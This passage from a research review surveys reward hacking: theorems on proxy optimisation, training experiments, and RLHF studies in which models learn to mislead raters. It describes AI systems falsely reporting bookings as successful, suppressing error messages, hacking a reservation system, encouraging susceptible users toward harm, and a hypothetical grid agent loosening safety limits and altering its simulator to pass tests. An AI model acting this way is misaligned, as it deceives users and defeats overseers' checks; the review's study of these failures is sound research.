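This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it compares situations instead of actions, because changing a single action can lead a policy to a very different situation. A booking system that shares the user's card details with every restaurant on one occasion, and otherwise acts normally, has barely changed its actions. Second, χ² penalises rare events more heavily. If a policy takes a one-in-a-million option once in a thousand cases, the KL divergence is about 0.006 but χ² is about 1.

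Kwa and colleagues note that their result exposes a weakness in KL even when KL compares situations. The χ² penalty avoids this weakness if the proxy's scores under the base policy have finite variance, because the proxy can then rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. But developers still have to estimate the proxy's correlation with a true reward that they can't measure directly. The guarantee's value also depends on the base policy, since staying close to a harmful one preserves much of its harm.

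### Highly capable systems with fixed goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, examines a much more capable optimiser. Its objective is "consequentialist", meaning that it rewards outcomes regardless of how they are achieved. The optimiser has an exact model of how its environment responds to every policy and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward. Developers set the proxy beforehand, without knowing which environment the optimiser will face.

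Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A system that knows nothing about its environment or what people want might act at random. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A highly capable robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. They assume that this second outcome is much worse, and define a catastrophe as performance below some threshold between the two. The definition is broad, since with a threshold at the top of that range, anything worse than the best uninformed policy would be a catastrophe.

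The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Random edits would do little damage, because getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. A very capable agent could do more harm if its objective were based on the number of power cuts and the results of simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent would loosen the limits. It would then alter the simulator so that the software still passed. The agent would score better on this proxy, but the risk of a serious blackout would rise.

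Developers could forbid these two tricks, but there would be others. Theorem 1 puts a lower limit on how much information about people's wants a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × KL(safety threshold ‖ arbitrary-goal level)

Attainability is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The arbitrary-goal level is half a standard deviation above the average true reward when the system pursues the best objective that carries no information about what people want. Both levels enter the KL term as probabilities.

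Attainability is in the denominator because developers write the objective before they know which outcomes will be possible. If only one restaurant in a thousand will have a table, and nobody knows which, naming one good restaurant helps little. The objective has to rank a good one first in each of roughly a thousand different situations.

The size of the requirement depends on numbers that nobody knows. With a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary-goal level of 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent. They suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome completely takes much more information than picking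 out one of many safe outcomes, so their conclusion holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the value of one outcome is no evidence about the value of any other. Real objectives generalise. For example, someone who likes one quiet restaurant will probably like another. Theorem 2 allows for this by grouping outcomes that are equally good, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays just as large. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group contains a thousand outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a thousand, then the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%. Dividing by 63% instead of by one in a thousand multiplies the requirement by 1.6 instead of 1,000.

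Perfect knowledge of the environment is the least realistic assumption. The theorem doesn't directly apply to a system with partial knowledge, which may be unable to reach the extreme outcomes that make a perfect optimiser dangerous. But such a system can also cause accidents by acting on false beliefs, which the model leaves out. Ignorance isn't always harmless either. Random edits to grid software are safe because people review them, but random commands sent straight to the grid might cause harm.

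Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can beat both extremes. In Theorem 3, a KL penalty keeps the system close to the best uninformed behaviour. However little information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some penalty strength lead to a better result than uninformed behaviour, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Similarly, the booking system with corrupted records does better when it searches 100 restaurants than when it searches 10 or 10,000.

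This is an existence result, so developers can't use it to find the right penalty or to tell whether their current proxy would work. It is compatible with the result of Kwa and colleagues because a KL penalty can fail with some proxies and succeed with others.

### Agents that weaken the evaluation

In all of these proofs, the scoring method stays the same while the system optimises. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider what happens if capable agents make their own work harder to assess.

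One paper proves that when a fixed evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, an agent puts too little effort into the rest. It then argues that adding tools makes this worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Counting each tool and each pair, there could be 55 things to check with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. If developers can run only five checks per tool, their coverage falls from 91% to 10%. These figures count possible problems and don't measure harm, since most pairs of tools may matter very little.

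Wang and Huang conjecture that there is also a threshold of capability, which they define as the total effort an agent can spend. Below the threshold, the agent gains most by improving its work. But improvements bring diminishing returns, so above the threshold it gains more by spending some effort on making its output harder to evaluate. Just above the threshold, in a "capability trap", a more capable agent could leave people worse off.

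Below the threshold, Wang and Huang expect that greater capability always benefits people. This is more optimistic than the theorems about incomplete objectives, in which a system removes whatever the proxy omits. Wang and Huang's agent gives some weight to what people really want, and its effort can only add quality, so it neglects unmeasured aspects but doesn't destroy them.

Wang and Huang state that they have not proved the conjecture. A proof of a single threshold would need to show that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability, and they have not shown this in general. They also assume that evaluation never covers more as agents become more capable, on the grounds that complex work is harder to judge. That is plausible if the evaluators stay the same, but developers can use more capable models to check the work. Whether an agent reaches the threshold would then depend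 on how quickly the evaluators improve compared with the agents.

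## Training experiments in which the true objective is known

The booking system's developers can't see how good an evening really was, so they can't tell when further optimisation starts to do harm. In an experiment, researchers can write both the proxy and the true objective. They train a system on the proxy alone, score its behaviour on both, and compare the scores as they vary the size of the model or the length of training. Such experiments can show whether and when a particular proxy fails, which the proofs mostly leave open. The experiments can't show how often real proxies fail, because the researchers chose both the true objective and the error in the proxy, and may have picked an error likely to cause trouble.

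### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment of this kind. They trained policies in four simulators:

- **Traffic:** the policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that imitate human drivers.
- **Epidemic:** the policy raises or lowers restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
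- **Glucose:** the policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid:** the policy flies a plane over a river in an Atari game and shoots at enemies.

The experiments used nine faulty proxies of three types. A misweighted proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something other than what matters, such as average speed instead of average journey time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers too little of the world. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

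| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall as models grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed instead of journey time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near a junction | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
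| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting, not points | Wrong concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Wrong concept | Yes | No |

True reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell sharply once models passed a certain size. It fell under only one of the four misweighted proxies, compared with four of the other five, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to support a general rule.

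The clearest case is the traffic simulator where the proxy is average speed. A self-driving car has to join a busy highway from a slip road. Under smaller policies it merges, which slows the other cars slightly. Under larger policies it stops on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, and all 20 would travel at 27 miles an hour if the car merged. If it stops and the other 19 travel at 30, the average speed is 28.5 instead of 27, although the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

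The shift is probably sudden because a car either merges or it doesn't, so slightly smaller policies show little sign of it. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from past trends won't catch every failure. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one task.

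*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when a language model will begin reward hacking during training on tasks such as coding. It defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts exploit a loophole. It uses a few completed training runs to simulate when the onset would occur in a run that hasn't started. In its coding tasks, models that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not always reach the onset sooner, so the initial rate is not enough to predict it.

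### Four measures of capability

Pan and colleagues measured capability in four ways. For model size, they varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator. They tested each of the others in one simulator:

- **Training time:** in Riverraid, true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued.
- **Precision of actions:** in traffic, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered true reward.
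- **Quality of observations:** in the epidemic, more testing for infection left the proxy reward about the same and lowered true reward slightly.

The proxy reward barely changed in the last two results, so they don't fit the explanation that a capable system scores higher on the proxy at people's expense. Better control may have given the policy more ways to reach the same score, some of them worse for people.

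The Riverraid result also qualifies the table. The experiment used the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, which did no harm as models grew but did harm when they trained for longer. Whether greater capability is dangerous can therefore depend on whether a researcher increases model size or training time.

Greater capability improved the true objective, the game score, under the other Riverraid proxy, which rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible. Larger policies fired less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

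Two of the five falls in true reward depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the glucose simulator, larger policies gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counted as a failure because the true objective was the expected cost to the patient, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. A patient who could easily afford insulin would prefer the larger policy. In the epidemic simulation, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care admissions and average restrictions low. They lost true reward because the public might resent strict rules when few people seemed to be ill.

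*Correlated Proxies* uses three of the same simulators to test the χ² penalty on unfamiliar situations. It reverses the glucose objectives, so the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin and the true objective is the patient's health. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Simulator | Ordinary policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
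|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was far worse than not training at all. With the penalty, training on the same faulty proxies led to improvements. These were about 85% as large as the improvements from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose experiments, but only 11% as large in the epidemic experiment. The results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report them for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a real developer couldn't observe the true reward. Still, they change the conclusion to draw from the 2022 experiments, because they show that a wrong proxy need not make things worse if training keeps the policy close to sensible behaviour.

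Each of these policies could do only one task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid puzzles. The models received a visible reward, while a hidden reward measured whether they had behaved as intended. Training raised the visible reward but failed to improve the hidden one, and sometimes lowered it. Larger models had the same problem. Çağatan and Zhao think the models' initial competence is partly responsible, because a model that can already score in one way keeps doing so and never discovers the safer route. They could do only a limited set of runs at the largest sizes.

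### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, applied the same design to RLHF in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

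Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best of several answers: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α describes how much the early optimisation helps, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that benefit. Both curves rise and then fall, eventually below the starting point.

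If α is 1 and β is 0.2, and the system picks the best of a set of answers, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. The whole gain disappears when d reaches 5, but that would require choosing from about 200 billion answers, which nobody would do. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the policy the last step produced. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty. The second formula then implies that the gain disappears after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

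Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using experiments that selected from up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Larger proxy reward models had lower values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results substantially, while repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

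Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score rose in line with the square root of log M, which grows very slowly. Over this 500-fold increase in data, it rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

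They also prove, in a simplified model where rewards follow a bell curve, that the useful amount of KL divergence grows with log M. Developers who want to optimise twice as hard would therefore have to roughly square the number of comparisons, M. But the experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model rather than training one. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M instead of its square root fitted almost as well.

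*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that training on some proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, at least for the first few passes through the data. A proxy that gives the policy's answers widely different scores speeds up learning, even if some of the scores are wrong. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that scoring mediocre answers too low can help by keeping the policy from getting stuck on them.

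### Larger policies and larger judges

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit a given reward model sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is evidence against a simple link between capability and harm from proxy failure, though they tested only two sizes.

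*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested policies of four sizes, with mixed results. The policies wrote stories, and a separate language model with 4 billion parameters judged which of two stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict.

| Policy size (parameters) | When the gold score peaked, with a reasoning judge |
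|---|---|
| 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion | Near the end of training, at about step 460 |
| 4 billion | About step 320 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 |

The largest policy reached the highest peak but also declined first, as one would expect if larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But with verdict-only judges, larger policies did better. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The largest policy's early decline does not directly contradict the result from Gao and colleagues, because they located the peaks by KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues used training step. A policy that changes faster will peak at an earlier step even if it peaks at the same divergence.

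The experiment also shows that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

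Some tests examine reward models without using them in training. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 1,203 pairs of answers, each containing a good answer and one with flaws such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. They tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 79.9% of them. The figure was 84.1% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 82.8% for one with 3 billion, but only 71.8% for another with 8 billion.

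Size may still help when other things are equal, since a 1.8-billion-parameter model from the same family as the largest scored 70.0%. But differences between developers' methods mattered at least as much, and every model had weaknesses. One chose the good answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer had its caveats removed. Liu and colleagues got large improvements without enlarging the models, by editing the final scoring layer to make it less sensitive to particular flaws. They did not test whether the edited models would also remain reliable under optimisation.

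### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to sound like a lawyer. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 legal questions that each required a yes or no at the end of the response.

| | Before training | After training |
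|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, as a share of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

The model had learned to write long, lawyerly responses that didn't commit to an answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer seems to have risen, but this is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right.

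Sahoo and Shenk argue that the proxy made leaving out the final answer the best strategy, because doing so lost no reward and left room for more text that earned it. But the model may simply have run out of room before it reached the answer. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, while the proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which would not fit. By the end of training, responses filled the whole limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without repeating the test with a higher limit. They also trained the model only once.

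Either way, the proxy caused the failure, and a different reward could prevent it. A bare "yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy, while the long responses scored about 1. For a short correct answer to compete, a bonus for correct answers would have to exceed about 2 points. Asking for the answer first would be easier than adding such a bonus.

How much harm the training did depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The average fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the original model was wrong almost as often as it was right. If a wrong answer loses 2 points instead, the average rises from −0.30 to about zero. A client might reasonably prefer no answer to legal advice that is wrong nearly half the time.

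### When the gold standard is also a proxy

A large reward model can itself be exploited. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit their "true" reward model, so they did not train a language model directly on it. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on Reddit votes for stories by human writers. In one setting, when a policy reached its highest gold score, 94% of its stories began with the same line. When a different, larger language model compared stories from policies with the two kinds of judge, it chose the verdict-only side's story in 42 of 80 cases. The gold model also gave only verdicts, so it may have favoured policies whose judges had similar preferences.

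We can know exactly how well a system scored on the true objective without knowing why it behaved well. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, a model got a high hidden reward for not avoiding a tile that could shut it down, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Gao and colleagues identify another difference between their setup and real training. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. This error can't occur with the gold model, because the experiment defines its scores as correct.

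## Training experiments with mistaken human judges

Training on ratings assumes that raters see everything that matters to them and judge it well. This assumption fails in Dragan's version of the earlier booking example. The restaurant is full, so the assistant hacks the reservation system and puts the user's name on someone else's table. The user sees only a successful reservation and gives it a thumbs up, which makes the assistant more likely to do this again.

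The error in this example is in the rating. A reward model that predicted the user's approval perfectly would still reward the assistant for taking other people's tables, so a larger reward model or more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. When the ratings are sound but the reward model predicts them badly, better data can help. An experiment can contain both errors, and the right remedy depends on which one caused the harm.

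Making an assistant more capable doesn't solve the problem. Dragan thinks that language models increasingly know what people would disapprove of, but that nobody has a reliable way to make this knowledge the target of training. People could correct an assistant that misunderstood its user, because it would have no reason to hide what it had done, but an assistant that could predict their objection would have such a reason.

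OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which human evaluators watched a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues, which was easy because they had noticed the problem and knew what the evaluators couldn't see.

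### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does in such cases. In their model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the behaviour by its average value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF then favours whatever looks best to the rater. For any policy:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

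Suppose a system moves from the best policy to the one that looks best to the rater, and this raises the apparent value but lowers the true value. The rater must then be overestimating more or underestimating less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation "deceptive inflation", where the system makes its results look better than they are. They call reduced underestimation "overjustification", where the system gives up true value to make a good impression. Their Theorem 4.5 states that at least one of the two must occur, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

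In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. If the user doesn't suspect this, training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting going through last week's work, when a 15-minute summary would have left time to plan the next steps.

Both failures can come from the same task. Suppose the user asks the booking system to arrange a birthday cake, which the restaurant agrees to half the time. A cake is worth 4 to the user, and no cake is worth 0. The system normally sends a message only if the restaurant refuses. It can also send a long report when the restaurant agrees, but reading it lowers the value to the user by 1. A user who hears nothing can't tell whether the system has arranged a cake or never asked for one. In that case, a trusting user thinks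 a cake is 90% likely, while a wary user thinks it is 20% likely.

| What the system does | True average value | Apparent value to the trusting user | Apparent value to the wary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, and reports only a refusal | 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Asks, and sends a long report if the restaurant agrees | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Never asks | 0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Training on the trusting user's ratings teaches the system never to ask, which looks excellent to that user but achieves nothing. Training on the wary user's ratings teaches it to send long reports, which waste some of the user's time. No level of trust leads to the best policy, because never asking always produces silence, while asking produces it only half the time. Lang and colleagues simulated a similar task, in which an assistant installs a software package. Ordinary training taught the assistant to skip the installation when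 the rater was trusting and to produce long logs when the rater was wary.

Developers could do better if they knew what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that had the simulated rater's exact beliefs. In four test cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the informed version found it three times. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings were not enough to determine what the rater wanted. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so even with a perfect model of the rater, developers can't learn how much the rater would mind the suppression.

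Nobody knows a real person's beliefs this precisely. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing them by a smaller number of features that people care about. If the developers know that an evaluator believed the robot was holding the ball, they can count the praise as praise for holding the ball. They could likewise count the thumbs up in Dragan's example as approval of finding a free table. This removes the reward for taking someone else's table, but the assistant can learn how bad that is only from other ratings. Lang and Forré propose using adapted language models to supply the beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

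### Real evaluators and wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for real people to catch. They used two tasks where the right answer was known:

- **Reading:** a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them.
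- **Programming:** a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

No one rated answers during training. For the reading task, the team used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. The models had about 7 billion parameters. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task.

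| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

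The answers were hardly more accurate than before. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so the cause wasn't a lack of effort. Those programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory.

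Much of this apparently strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people has not held up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading task and found that the model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, although the passages averaged about 5,000. They estimate that in 86–88% of cases this was too little to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding right.

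Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had this model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn the task, though the choice of model or the instructions also contributed to the original result.

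Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted online as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point is weak, because the evaluators in their own test had the passage, though only for three minutes. The reward model had less information than the people it stood in for, so the result on the reading task mostly shows an error in the reward model, which developers can correct by supplying the text.

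The programming result is more credible. Its reward deliberately copied a weakness in how people check programs, so it is closer to an error in the rating. Chandna and colleagues found that the training setup had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the programming experiment or any of the tests with people. The evidence is still limited, since it comes from ten students and the rise in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

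### Simulated users who are easy to win over

Carroll, who helped to write the critique, accepts that training on users' feedback can teach a system to mislead them. Hired raters are usually anonymous to the model, but users reveal things about themselves in conversation, and the model can adapt to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users and give each conversation a thumbs up or down. The chatbot had 8 billion parameters and had already gone through safety training.

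In one task, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

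In another task, users talked about harmful wishes, such as wanting to take drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users respond well to encouragement and the rest prefer sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. The descriptions of the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the descriptions didn't mention this.

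Maximising approval should produce this behaviour, because a chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can please both. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, and encouraging no one would lose the approval of the susceptible 2%. The behaviour is also hard to catch, since a developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

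Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Developers who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers also used a separate language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every task. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting success, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, a behaviour the filter was worse at recognising.

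Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed most of the harm. Scores often didn't change even when every user was susceptible, and they matched the original model's when only 2% of users were. Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help either. When Williams and colleagues had it reason in writing before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

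The same behaviour appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models do it more. It also can't show how many real users would reward such advice, because the researchers set the number of simulated users who did so in advance.

### Reactions from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's AI chatbot on reactions from real users, who can put a heart on a reply they like. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave. The team then gave hearts different weights in training and tested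 each resulting chatbot with real users, on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who hadn't finished.

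The reward model correctly predicted that these replies would earn more hearts. The main problem was that hearts were a poor measure of help. They are also so rare that a 28% rise means 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100, so hearts are little evidence of what users thought of the rest. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, because it comes from a reward model trained on expert raters' choices. Still, a 16% fall is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that training maintained helpfulness.

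*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar trouble with a production chatbot. Users tend to give a thumbs up to the final answer and not to a clarifying question, so a reward model trained on thumbs gives long answers higher scores than clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up as the conversation ends, when polite flattery is common, and the paper compares the result to the flattery episode in ChatGPT. Separately, the share of positive ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could predict the rating from the type of request alone. The developers stopped using these models as direct training targets and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

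### Asking for the rating later

If raters are wrong because they can't foresee the results of an answer, developers can have them rate it after they have seen the results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with assistants that helped customers choose a product. Only the assistant could see the products' features. In training, language models played both the customers and the raters. One assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had bought something and found out whether it met their needs.

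The outcomes were simulated too, because waiting for real ones would be slow and could expose people to harm. An assistant can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but this doesn't change simulated outcomes that are independent of its claims. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none on offer had it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while one trained on later ratings said that none did.

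The team then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 real people. Value was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one cheaply.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
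| Average value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is good evidence that real people make this error, because they rated the misleading assistant as highly as the honest one until they learned the outcome. With immediate ratings, the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a shopping test. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but it also made empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims more common.

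The shopping task suits this remedy unusually well because the customer had one clear requirement and soon learned whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Later ratings wouldn't help in Dragan's example, because the user has a pleasant evening and the person who lost the table never rates the assistant.

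Lang and colleagues also mention combining cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on a full record. This would expose the stolen table, but the penalty has to be large. Suppose approval is worth 1 point, an honest report that the restaurant is full is worth 0, and someone checks 5% of bookings. Taking tables still scores higher on average than honesty unless the assistant loses more than 19 points each time it is caught.

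## Tests of whether more capable language models exploit their tasks more

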